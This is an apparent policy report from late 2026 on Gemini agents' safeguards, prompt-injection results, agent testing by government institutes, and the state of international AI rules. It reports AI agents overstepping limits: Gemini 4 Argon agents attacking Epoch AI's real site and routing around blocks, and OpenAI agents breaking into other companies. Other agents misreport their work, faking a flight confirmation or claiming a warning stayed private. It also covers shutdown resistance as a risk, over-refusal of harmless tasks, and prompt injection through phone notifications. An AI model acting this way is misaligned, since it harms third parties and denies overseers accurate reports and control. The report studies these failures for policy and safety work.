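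If these guardrails don't stop an unwanted action, the user has to notice it and reverse it. Chrome shows each step in a work log, and Spark lists the steps it has completed and the files it has read or changed. Reversing a step is mostly manual. In Google's office apps, the user follows a link in Spark's confirmation and corrects the change there. This works for a meeting Spark moved to the wrong day, but it won't help with a message someone has already read. It may not help with lost files either, since a record of the agent's steps wouldn't have restored the drive that Antigravity erased.

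### What a 95% catch rate leaves

Suppose, as an invented example, that people give Google's agents a million tasks a day, and the agents take an unrequested action in 0.1% of them, or 1,000 tasks. A check that stops 95% of those actions would still let through 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. A safeguard that sounds nearly perfect can therefore let through enough unrequested actions to cause regular complaints.

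The check will also block some harmless tasks. If it stops 1% of the 999,000, it interrupts 9,990, more than ten for every unrequested action it prevents. Google could make the check more lenient, but then it would miss more of the 1,000 unrequested actions.

A second check that also caught 95% would leave only two or three unrequested actions a day if its mistakes were unrelated to the first's. That assumption is optimistic for models of the same family. Google built the Critic with Gemini, so the two may make some of the same mistakes. If the second check caught only half of what the first missed, 25 actions a day would still get through.

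The 95% figure also applies to a single attempt. Letting Gemini make a new plan after a veto is useful when the first plan was just clumsy. But if Gemini kept proposing equally bad actions and the check had an independent 5% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one of five got through would be 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). An agent therefore needs a limit on how many times it may try again.

Google could try to catch the last 50 by asking users to approve every task. At five seconds a prompt, users would spend a combined total of about 1,400 hours a day on approvals. Someone who gave the agent ten tasks a day would see one of the 50 about once every five and a half years. By then they would have approved about 20,000 harmless tasks and would probably have stopped reading the prompts.

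Prompting users less often can catch more problems. Suppose that half of the 50 problems occur in the 2% of tasks that send, buy or delete something, and that users notice 80% of problems when prompts are rare but only 20% when a prompt appears every time. Prompting only for those tasks would catch 20 problems, while prompting for every task would catch 10.

| When the agent asks | Prompts a day | Problems a prompt could reveal | Problems users stop |
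|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Before consequential tasks | 20,000 | 25 | 20 |
| Before every task | 1,000,000 | 50 | 10 |

With these numbers, asking users to approve every action takes fifty times as many prompts as asking selectively and stops half as many unwanted actions. It would stop more only if users kept noticing over 40% of the problems, which seems optimistic when they see the same screen ten times a day. Chrome's designers face the same trade-off, and Parker writes that they will adjust the system to "reduce unnecessary friction while improving security".

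### How well the layers have held

Google's own tests show that training helps, but many attacks still succeed. SecurityWeek reported that in one email scenario, a type of automated prompt-injection attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5. Google DeepMind (2025) acknowledged that "no model is completely immune" and said it aimed to make attacks harder and more expensive.

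Those models are old now, and Google disclosed less about their successor, Gemini 3. Its launch materials described stronger resistance to prompt injection but gave no figure, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged*. Anthropic published a figure for its browser agent. Before safeguards, an attacker that adapted to the agent's behaviour succeeded in 31.5% of attempts across 129 test environments. This figure can't be compared with Google's older ones because the tests were different. But it gives outsiders a baseline for judging Anthropic's next agent, and they had nothing similar for Gemini 3.

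Released products also have gaps. Researchers at the security company SafeBreach found that malicious text in notifications from apps such as WhatsApp and Slack could make Gemini's voice assistant on Android take unauthorised actions. Google patched the flaw in 2026, which is how security testing is supposed to work. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, *Google Gemini AI Vulnerability Exploited via Malicious Notifications on Android*, mentions demonstrations but no victims. More such flaws are likely, because an assistant that reads more of what arrives on a phone gives outsiders more ways to influence it.

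A test in November 2026 was more worrying. Trajectory Labs, an AI safety research company, told agents running on Gemini 4 Argon, Google's most powerful model, to get the official answers to questions that didn't exist, and never to stop or give up. According to 凤凰网's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026), about 40 agents tried to gain unauthorised access to the real website of Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, although Google's safeguards for developers' use of the model were switched on. Some continued after the researchers moved the exercise to a copy of the site and tried to block access to the original.

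Trajectory Labs designed the test to see whether the agents would break limits, and ordering them never to give up on an impossible task made that more likely. The result therefore doesn't show how often Gemini behaves like this in ordinary use. The test also didn't involve Chrome's Critic or Spark's confirmation prompts. But nobody had asked the agents to break into anything, and neither the model's training nor the safeguards around it kept them from trying. In the accident of May 2026, Gemini stopped once it recognised that its targets were real companies. In November, some agents recognised that they were working on a copy and went back to the real site.

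Better training might prevent Gemini from acting unprompted, but only if what it learns from its training examples carries over to situations that nobody thought to include. For example, training it never to text anyone unasked might stop unwanted texts but not unwanted calendar invitations.

Google looks for such behaviour before users find it. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses "specification gaming, cheating and overreach", and overreach is close to what Lee described. However, models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently in them. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes a way to reduce this problem. Researchers give Gemini coding tasks in Google's real alignment research projects, where it has the opportunity to tamper with safeguards but no legitimate reason to. They don't plant weaknesses in the code, so the model has fewer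 clues that it is being tested.

### What Google requires before a release

Ten days before Hassabis met Lee, Google published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), its rules for releasing its most advanced models. The framework defines levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. Some levels concern misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and others concern automating AI research, which could make AI harder to control.

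Google has to test how close a new frontier model comes to these levels before first releasing it outside the company. If the model reaches none of them, Google treats the risk as acceptable. If the model reaches one, Google has to develop safeguards, test them and assess the remaining risk. For the most serious levels, known in the framework as critical, it must also write a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body then decides whether the release can go ahead. Google may skip the initial tests for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version of a model needs new tests only if it is so much more capable that the earlier conclusion may no longer hold.

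Version 3.1 also added lower "tracked" levels, including one about control. A model reaches this level if it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google must then reassess the risk periodically, including the risk from using the model inside the company. If that risk is too high, Google must add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

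None of this would have prevented the text to A's acquaintance. The framework covers severe or significant harm and leaves everything else to Google's other safety practices, so a model could pass every test in it and still email the wrong person.

Google also judges its own compliance. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new version, welcomes the tracked levels but calls the governance section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement. That seems fair, since the governance section has three sentences and doesn't name a person or committee that can stop a release. When assessing misuse, Google may consider whether competitors already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add less risk. This reasoning is sound for any one company, but if every company followed it, the least careful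 could lower the standard for all of them.

On 30 September 2026, Google announced that it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

### Safeguards that people can control

Hassabis also told Lee that people would need safeguards they could control by the time AI became more autonomous. The November test suggests that people need them already. 凤凰网 reported that the agents sent 36,411 requests in three hours. That is more than three a second, too fast for anyone to review them one at a time. Trajectory Labs told Epoch AI about the unauthorised activity the next morning.

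Spark raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* promises an agent that gets work done "even while you're sleeping", but Spark's help page tells users that their "active supervision is the most important way to protect against risk". Users can't supervise Spark while they sleep, and it can run up to 15 tasks at once. Google acknowledges on the help page that users who are offline when a scheduled task runs may be unable to stop an unintended action. It advises against scheduling sensitive tasks, which means giving up part of what the product offers.

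Pressing Stop in Chrome's side panel ends Gemini's browsing there but doesn't cancel the task. According to Google, Gemini then determines how to proceed, which may mean giving up, switching to another tool or continuing in a remote browser. To cancel the whole task, the user has to press a different Stop button, in Spark's text box. There are good reasons to let an agent recover from an interruption, but someone who presses Stop in alarm probably expects the whole task to stop.

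A stop button also has to work if the model resists it. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added to its framework the risk that an advanced model might try to prevent people from shutting it down or modifying it, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). There is no evidence that Spark does this, but the possibility is a good reason to put the stop button, spending limits and lists of permitted contacts in ordinary software that the model can't change.

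Such controls suit autonomous agents better than constant approval requests, because people set them once and the software applies them however fast the agent acts. A user could limit Spark to messaging three colleagues, then leave it unattended. However, users control only some of the safeguards. They can disconnect an app or refuse a purchase, but Google decides how strict the Critic is, which actions trigger a prompt and what Stop does.

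## Are international norms for AI lacking?

Google sets most of the limits on what Gemini can do, so a government that wants stricter ones has to make rules that Google must follow. Lee had raised the issue of international rules for safe AI before he complained to Hassabis that they fall short. In September 2025 he chaired a UN Security Council debate on AI, where he called on countries to unite behind a principle of "responsible use", according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Jaemyung's Opening Remarks at the UN Security Council Open Debate*.

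Lee was right that international norms for AI were lacking, although by 27 April 2026 governments and companies had produced at least eight sets of promises, principles or laws on AI. Six of them imposed no legal duties. The other two were a treaty and an EU law, and the EU could not yet fine anyone for breaking the part of its law that applies to models such as Gemini.

### What existed in April 2026

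Some of the most relevant promises came from the AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and the United Kingdom co-chaired in May 2024. Ten countries and the EU signed its main declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a longer ministerial statement the next day. China signed neither. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) reproduces both texts.

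The ministers' statement comes closest to addressing Lee's question about Gemini. Its list of severe risks includes a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying itself without explicit human approval. "Propensity" refers to what a model tends to do, which Google has tested much less than what its models can do. But the ministers only "recognize" this risk and "note the importance" of gathering more data on it. They didn't name a test that models must pass or a body to check that they do. They hoped to propose thresholds for severe risk before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but that summit ended without agreed thresholds. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign its declaration.

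Sixteen companies made their own promises in Seoul, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, each company must publish a safety framework, define which risks it considers intolerable, and not develop or release a model that exceeds those limits. Google signed, and its published framework is the Frontier Safety Framework. Each company therefore sets its own limits and decides whether it has crossed them.

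There was already reason to doubt such promises. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, four leading developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Six months later, three of them had not yet given the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, welcomed the Seoul commitments but told Tech Monitor that they "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

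The table lists the main international texts as they stood on the day of the meeting.

| Text | Whom it binds | Legally binding? | Does it cover AI that acts beyond its instructions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code of conduct, 2023 | Companies that adopt it | No | Partly, for example models that copy themselves |
| Seoul Declaration and ministers' statement, 2024 | Governments that signed | No | Yes, if the risk is severe |
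| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | Companies that signed | No | Only if a company's own framework does |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | States that ratify it | Yes, once in force | Indirectly, through duties on oversight and reliability |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue, 2025 | Nobody | No | The panel can study it |
| APEC AI Initiative, 2025 | 21 Asia-Pacific economies | No | No specific rule |
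| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Governments that endorsed it | No | No specific rule |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Companies that supply AI in the EU, wherever they are based | Yes | Yes, for the most powerful models |

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, left states considerable freedom in how they apply its convention to private companies. The UN panel has 40 scientists, who may describe risks but not prescribe policy. The first session of the dialogue was three months away when Lee and Hassabis met.

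The EU AI Act goes much further. Since August 2025, the makers of the most powerful models have had to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Google has signed a code of practice that helps companies comply with the Act and lists loss of human control as one of those risks. But the Act is the law of one region, and South Korea has no say in it.

Where these texts cover autonomous behaviour, they deal mostly with disasters, as does Google's own framework, so they would have done little about the January message to A's acquaintance. A person in A's position has to rely on ordinary consumer and liability law. Lee raised Gemini's behaviour and the lack of norms in the same meeting, but better international norms would probably not have fixed the problem he had heard about.

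### Commercial competition

Competition between companies was one of the two reasons Hassabis gave Lee why norms were hard to establish. He put it more strongly in June, when he described "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history and worried about a "race to the bottom" among AI companies (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). In late July more than 1,200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked Washington to help build a way of slowing AI development (Nolan, 2026). They agreed with Hassabis about competition, writing in their petition, "Pacing the Frontier", that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

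Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. As an illustration, suppose two companies each score 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, while a company that races alone scores 4 and leaves its rival with 0. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and score 1. A penalty of more than one point for racing would make slowing down the better choice in either case. A company might therefore sincerely ask for a rule that it wouldn't follow on its own. But the penalty has to apply to every company able to race, which is difficult if some are in China.

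Competition doesn't rule out restraint. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and, without being asked to, broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause training its models, according to Axios. In November Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies can evidently pause briefly, but it is much harder to believe that one of them would stop for a year while the others carried on.

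### Rivalry between the United States and China

The other obstacle Hassabis named was the technological contest between the United States and China. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and calls for removing unnecessary regulation, as Klare (2026) recounts in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

The clearest evidence came in May 2026, less than a month after the meeting in Seoul, when the White House called off President Trump's signing of an order about three hours before the ceremony, with some executives already flying to Washington. The order would have invited AI companies to let the government examine their most powerful models before release. Participation was voluntary, and the draft expressly ruled out any licensing scheme. Trump said that the United States was leading China and that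 he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had telephoned that morning, reportedly to pass on fears that a voluntary review would become compulsory.

If rivalry with China could delay a voluntary domestic review, a binding agreement with China looks a long way off. Trump still signed a version of the order on 2 June. That same month his administration used export controls to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Washington has restrained its own companies despite the rivalry, but the rivalry has made it reluctant to commit to rules in advance, so there is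 no rule yet for other countries to join.

AI companies make the same argument. Anthropic has called for a coordinated slowdown, but it also says that "democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead" in AI so that they can shape its rules. That may be a good policy, but writing rules from a position of strength is different from getting both sides to accept them.

How much safety rules would set the United States back in its AI race with China depends on the rule. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that safety laws might add 1–2% to the cost of training a model. At 2%, the advantage would fall from 10 times to about 9.8 times (10 ÷ 1.02). This argument is persuasive for rules about testing and reporting, but it is of little use for judging a rule that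 makes companies wait, because the effect of waiting depends on how quickly competitors catch up.

The two governments can still agree on texts that require little of them. Both belong to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose leaders met in Gyeongju, South Korea, in November 2025, with Lee as chair. *APEC leaders launch 'AI for All' initiative* (Geducos, 2025) reports that they adopted a declaration committing them to harness AI for growth. Lee then handed the 2026 chairmanship to Chinese president Xi Jinping, according to Manila Bulletin's *APEC leaders launch AI for All vision* (2025). The rivalry seems to prevent binding rules more than declarations, which helps explain why the table above has so many declarations.

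### Hassabis's plan and the case against early rules

In July Hassabis published his own plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which differed noticeably from what he had told Lee. He wants the United States to go first, and doesn't mention Korea, the United Kingdom or Singapore. He proposes an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices stockbrokers under federal supervision. Companies would at first volunteer their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models from any country would have to pass them to enter the American market. Some tests could check for attempts to bypass guardrails, and the body could coordinate a slowdown if necessary. Hassabis hopes that other countries will build on this to develop shared standards.

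This approach is probably more realistic than starting with three countries that host few of the leading developers. In Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about Google DeepMind, likewise argues that Europe will have to follow the American lead. But this approach makes the world's rules depend on a government that had nearly abandoned a voluntary order two months earlier.

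Opponents of such plans suspect the companies' motives. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) says AI companies may want regulation "to cement their market position and block new competitors". Some supporters of regulation share this suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no rules are needed, then adds, "don't let's leave the solution to Anthropic and Open AI." Connor Leahy, who wants a ban on AI more capable than humans, objects to Hassabis's plan in particular. "We need to prohibit superintelligence, not give industry regulatory power," he writes in a reply reproduced in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*.

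Sacks thinks the danger is exaggerated and that developers are responsible for safety. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Frazier and Rozenshtein support a review but accept that it would slow useful work, because "a lab that participates ships later than one that doesn't". They also accept that officials who choose which organisations get early access to a model could pick winners and losers.

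Most of these people were arguing about American rules, but their objections apply at least as strongly to global ones. A country can repeal a bad law by itself, but it needs the other signatories' agreement to change a bad treaty.

The charge that Hassabis's plan would entrench the leading companies is only partly fair. The plan exempts start-ups and universities whose models fall below the frontier, so a small company would be exempt until it became a serious competitor. The board would have a majority of independent members, according to Axios. But the industry would provide most of the money, and the leading companies would at first be consulted on the tests that they and their future competitors have to pass. A company could most easily shape the rules in its favour through that consultation. Rules written by three governments would have the same weakness if those governments had to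 borrow their experts from Google.

The force of the objection about delay depends largely on how often companies release models and how long each review takes. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month period in which companies released six advanced models, or about two a month. At that rate, the government would have about six models under review at any time if each review took 90 days, the limit in the May draft, and about two if each took the 30 days Hassabis proposed. If the testing body lacked the staff to review six at once, a queue would form and delay useful models without making anyone safer. This is a good argument for short reviews and generous funding, but a weaker one for having no reviews.

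Hassabis's plan has a more serious gap. Eli Tyre, another critic quoted in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, asks whether a company could avoid the tests by using a model only internally. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies during OpenAI's own tests, and a check shortly before release comes too late to prevent that.

### What has changed since April

Lee had a good opportunity to propose rules on 24 July, when he addressed more than 230 technology executives, researchers and investors in San Francisco. Altman and Amodei were there, according to *President Lee to make Korea 'irreplaceable' in AI supply chains* (Nguyen, 2026). OpenAI had disclosed its agents' break-ins three days earlier. But Lee's *San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is mostly about chips, data centres and markets. He promised that Korea would become the country that uses AI "most rapidly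 and effectively". Responsible AI was the last of his four themes. He offered to share Korea's experience with its new AI law and invited other countries to cooperate, but he proposed no international safety rule and did not mention agents that act beyond their instructions.

The declaration therefore did nothing to narrow the gap Lee had described in April. This is understandable, since he was there to attract investment, and Nguyen reports that Korean and foreign companies agreed on a $950 billion semiconductor partnership. According to the Korea Times editorial *Korea's ambitious AI vision* (2026), the declaration needed more detail even as an industrial plan.

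Since 2 August, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate models such as Gemini, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A public authority can now punish a company that ignores the risk of its model escaping human control, which no authority could do under any of the Seoul promises. Koreans may benefit too, because Google is unlikely to train a separate, safer Gemini for Europe. However, the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Some of the worst unrequested actions of 2026 happened during tests, so the Act may not cover them.

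The United States introduced its voluntary review in early August. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that the review's terms remained unclear a month later. Other governments could copy such a review, but only if Washington publishes how it works.

On 12 September Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed. Hassabis wrote on X that the details needed refining but that the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). His position had changed considerably since 2023, when he refused to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause. He argued then that a pause would have to include the whole world, including China, and asked who would monitor it. His July plan partly answered the question of monitoring, but he still has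 no answer for how to get every country to take part.

The September statements weakened the obstacle of commercial competition, at least on paper, since the heads of rival companies now said they wanted the same thing. Amodei also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to check Anthropic's safety practices, and Altman said that OpenAI would accept similar oversight. These promises are useful but as voluntary as the ones from Seoul. The other obstacle remained. Asked about a slowdown the next day, Trump conceded that "we could put guardrails", then said that "whoever wins AI wins". According to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026), Sacks suggested that the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, which had set off the September alarm, was "orchestrated".

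Amodei went further in November and outlined a law for the leading American developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These rules would apply to models before release, a period Hassabis's plan seems to leave out. But Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Axios reported that Sacks called them regulatory capture, meaning that the companies would control their own regulator.

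As of early December, the dispute has not produced any law, so it has not narrowed the gap either. Even if Congress passed everything Amodei asked for, that would be American law, and other countries would have to adopt something similar before it became the kind of international norm that Lee said was missing.

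## What Korea, the United Kingdom and Singapore can do together

Hassabis told Lee that countries such as Korea, the United Kingdom and Singapore should build a broader framework together, though one account names the United States instead of the United Kingdom. No published account says what the framework would contain or whether companies would have to obey it.

Seven months later the three countries had not announced a three-way agreement. But they had already tested AI agents together as part of a larger group, and Korea and Singapore had run another test by themselves. These tests are the best available evidence of what a small coalition could do about agents that exceed their instructions.

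### What each country already has

Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and requires companies to tell people when a product uses generative AI. Companies that supply "high-impact" AI, meaning systems used in listed fields such as health care, hiring and lending, must also manage its risks and keep a person in charge of it. Developers of the largest models, broadly those trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, must identify and reduce risks throughout each model's life and monitor safety incidents.

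The Act has no specific rule about agents that do things nobody asked for. Sending text messages isn't one of the high-impact fields, so the duty to keep a person in charge would probably not have covered the message to A's acquaintance. If Gemini's training exceeded the threshold, Google would have to manage the risk of such behaviour, but the Act sets no test the model must pass. The largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

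Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside a state research institute. It evaluates models and develops ways of testing them, but it doesn't license them.

The United Kingdom's main contribution is its skill in testing AI models. In the replay of the July hacking exercise, its AI Security Institute compared Mythos 5's account of an attack with the model's actions. This is a more thorough test of unrequested action than anything in Korean law. However, the institute depends on companies for early access to their models and can't order a company to withhold a model from release.

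Singapore launched guidelines specifically for AI agents on the day Korea's Act took effect. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, 2026) calls them the first of their kind. The risks they address include unauthorised actions and automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too readily (Computer Weekly, 2026). According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026), the guidelines have four parts: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls, and helping users act responsibly.

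The first of these includes setting limits on an agent's powers, according to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* (2026). For a request such as "tell Minji I'm late", the company offering the assistant would decide beforehand whether the assistant may send messages and when a person must approve one. Of the three countries' rules, Singapore's come closest to addressing Lee's complaint. However, Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026) explains that compliance is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

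### Testing agents in nine languages

Korea, the United Kingdom and Singapore took part in a joint test of AI agents by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* also lists Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya and the European Commission as participants. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the work on cybersecurity.

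Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe the first strand in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. They gave agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. They tested two models that the report doesn't name, a larger closed one and a smaller one with downloadable weights. The tools were simulated, so no agent could send a real message or move real money.

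Some tasks were malicious requests, such as finding a fake passport, which the agent should have refused. Others were harmless requests that led the agent to a file or web page with hidden instructions. Only the tests on leaks used a third kind, well-meant requests that were vague or risky in a way the user hadn't noticed. One of these, like the problem of the two Minjis, asked the agent to send information to someone who shares a name with other contacts. The agent passed if it asked which person the user meant.

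The larger model passed about 46% of tasks on average, from 33% to 57% depending on the language. The smaller one averaged about 23%, from 14% to 35%. In the network's previous exercise, which tested conversation instead of action, models reached about 99% in their best category. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the size of the drop isn't reliable, but the results suggest that a model can be much safer in conversation than when it has tools.

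An agent could fail a task without doing harm, either by refusing a harmless request or by being unable to get its tools to work. In English, such breakdowns affected about 30% of the harmless tasks. Each model attempted each of the 156 tasks once per language, so a score of 46% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, which makes many of the differences between languages hard to interpret. The larger model did better in English than in other languages, but the smaller one didn't.

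Korea's institute also tested whether randomness in a model's output made agents less safe. It ran the larger model at eleven temperature settings from 0 to 1, five times each, and found no significant difference in pass rates.

The most useful finding for future cooperation may be how often automated marking differed from human marking. Two other models judged the agents' behaviour, and people who knew the languages then judged it independently. Depending on the language, one model disagreed with the people in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. The models were usually more lenient. In one task, an agent was told to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judging models classified the request as harmless. Automated marking is cheap, but these error rates are too high for a regulator to rely on it alone. Countries that share the work can each supply people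 who understand the language and can catch the models' mistakes.

Seah and colleagues say they mainly wanted to improve testing methods, not rank models. That is a reasonable aim for a young field, but it means nobody can use the results to choose a safer assistant or find out whether Gemini was one of the models tested.

### Routine office work in Korea and Singapore

Korea and Singapore then tested agents on 12 ordinary jobs, such as welcoming new employees, handling refunds and booking a flight. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for three large models, again unnamed. A fourth model played the user, and there was no attacker. The agents could see more information than they needed, as they often can in a real office.

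Each institute designed six jobs, then both ran all 12 on their own equipment, ten times per model. The table shows how often an agent did everything correctly and handled all the sensitive information properly.

| Model | Singapore's jobs, run by Singapore | Singapore's jobs, run by Korea | Korea's jobs, run by Singapore | Korea's jobs, run by Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
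| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

The agents met 74% to 94% of the individual requirements for doing the job and 80% to 100% of those for protecting information. Few runs were perfect because each job had several requirements, just as a message to Minji can go wrong in six ways.

An agent could complete its task and still behave unsafely. In one of Singapore's scenarios, a pushy customer with a delayed laptop order demanded the supplier's name and prices, which the agent was not allowed to reveal. When Singapore ran it, models A and C met every requirement for dealing with the order but broke at least one rule about information in every run.

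Some agents failed by taking actions no user would have wanted. A booking agent clicked "Pay" and, without checking the result, claimed to see a confirmation that wasn't there. It then put two flights in the user's calendar. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports that in an earlier version of the project, a customer service agent meant to give delivery updates offered cancellations and refunds it had no authority to give. Another agent couldn't open the company's data-sharing policy, so it invented one and followed that.

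A refund agent's failure looks more like what the British researchers saw in Mythos 5. The agent noted in its reasoning that it mustn't tell the customer about an internal risk warning, then sent the customer the warning and reported that it had kept it private. Clearer instructions would hardly have helped, since the agent had just repeated the relevant one to itself. But the warning appeared in what looks like an internal memo pasted onto the end of a polite reply, so the agent may have disclosed it carelessly rather than decided to break the rule.

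Five of the six pairs of results in the table are within five percentage points of each other, although the two institutes built their systems separately. That is more encouraging than Baek and colleagues suggest when they present the differences as a sign of how hard such tests are to reproduce. The exception is model B on Singapore's jobs, where chance is unlikely to explain the 23-point gap. A company that wanted to dispute an unfavourable result would point to that gap first, so the institutes would need to explain it before any government based a rule on the test.

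The samples are also too small to detect rare failures. When Singapore ran its own jobs, Model B handled information safely in all 60 runs. If those runs were independent and equally risky, that would rule out a failure rate above about 5%, but a rate of one in a thousand would almost certainly have gone unnoticed.

### Agreements before and after April

Lee was already working with Singapore on AI when Hassabis made his suggestion. He had met Prime Minister Lawrence Wong there eight weeks earlier, on 2 March 2026. *State Visit of the President of the Republic of Korea* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says the leaders agreed to explore frameworks for closer cooperation on AI, digital issues and cybersecurity. Their governments also exchanged five memoranda, including one on AI for public safety. Its title suggests that it is about using AI to protect the public, not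 about making AI itself safe.

Kendall's *Korea and Singapore Forge AI Partnership* reports that Korea also announced plans for a $300 million investment fund in Singapore by 2030. He writes that the leaders discussed their role as "responsible middle powers". In July the two countries agreed to set up a joint body to carry out a memorandum on digital cooperation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *South Korea and Singapore agreed to establish a bilateral digital consultative body* (2026).

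The nearest thing to the framework Hassabis suggested is a memorandum that the national standards bodies of Korea, the United Kingdom, Singapore, Australia and Canada signed on 11 June. Jhoo (2026), in *5 nations sign AI alliance pact to shape global tech rules*, says it covers "pre-standardization", which means agreeing on terms, requirements and test methods before anyone writes a formal standard. EnterpriseSG (2026), which signed for Singapore, says the memorandum should help standards keep up with AI development. Hong (2026), in *South Korea Partners with 4 Nations, Including UK and Australia*, reports that the five plan workshops, technical reports, guidelines, and pilot projects in fields such as manufacturing and health care.

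None of these accounts mentions Hassabis, and the five-country memorandum was probably in preparation before he spoke, since it was signed only six weeks later. It doesn't bind any AI company, and the published descriptions don't mention agents, but the three countries can use it to turn their joint tests into a common method. Kim Dae-ja, who heads the Korean standards agency, presented it as a way for more countries to be heard while the United States and China compete over standards. Singapore isn't treating the five-country group as a rival bloc, since it signed a separate memorandum with the American standards institute at the same series of events.

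Most other cooperation has been bilateral. The United Kingdom signed an AI safety memorandum with Australia in May (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security*, 2026). Canada's institute signed one with Korea's in July (Canada NewsWire, *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding*, 2026), and Canada renewed its partnership with the United Kingdom in October (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). The Japanese and Korean institutes also held their first joint technical workshop in October, with about 30 researchers and engineers attending (日本時事新聞, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*, 2026). These arrangements overlap a good deal, and linking them might achieve more than signing another.

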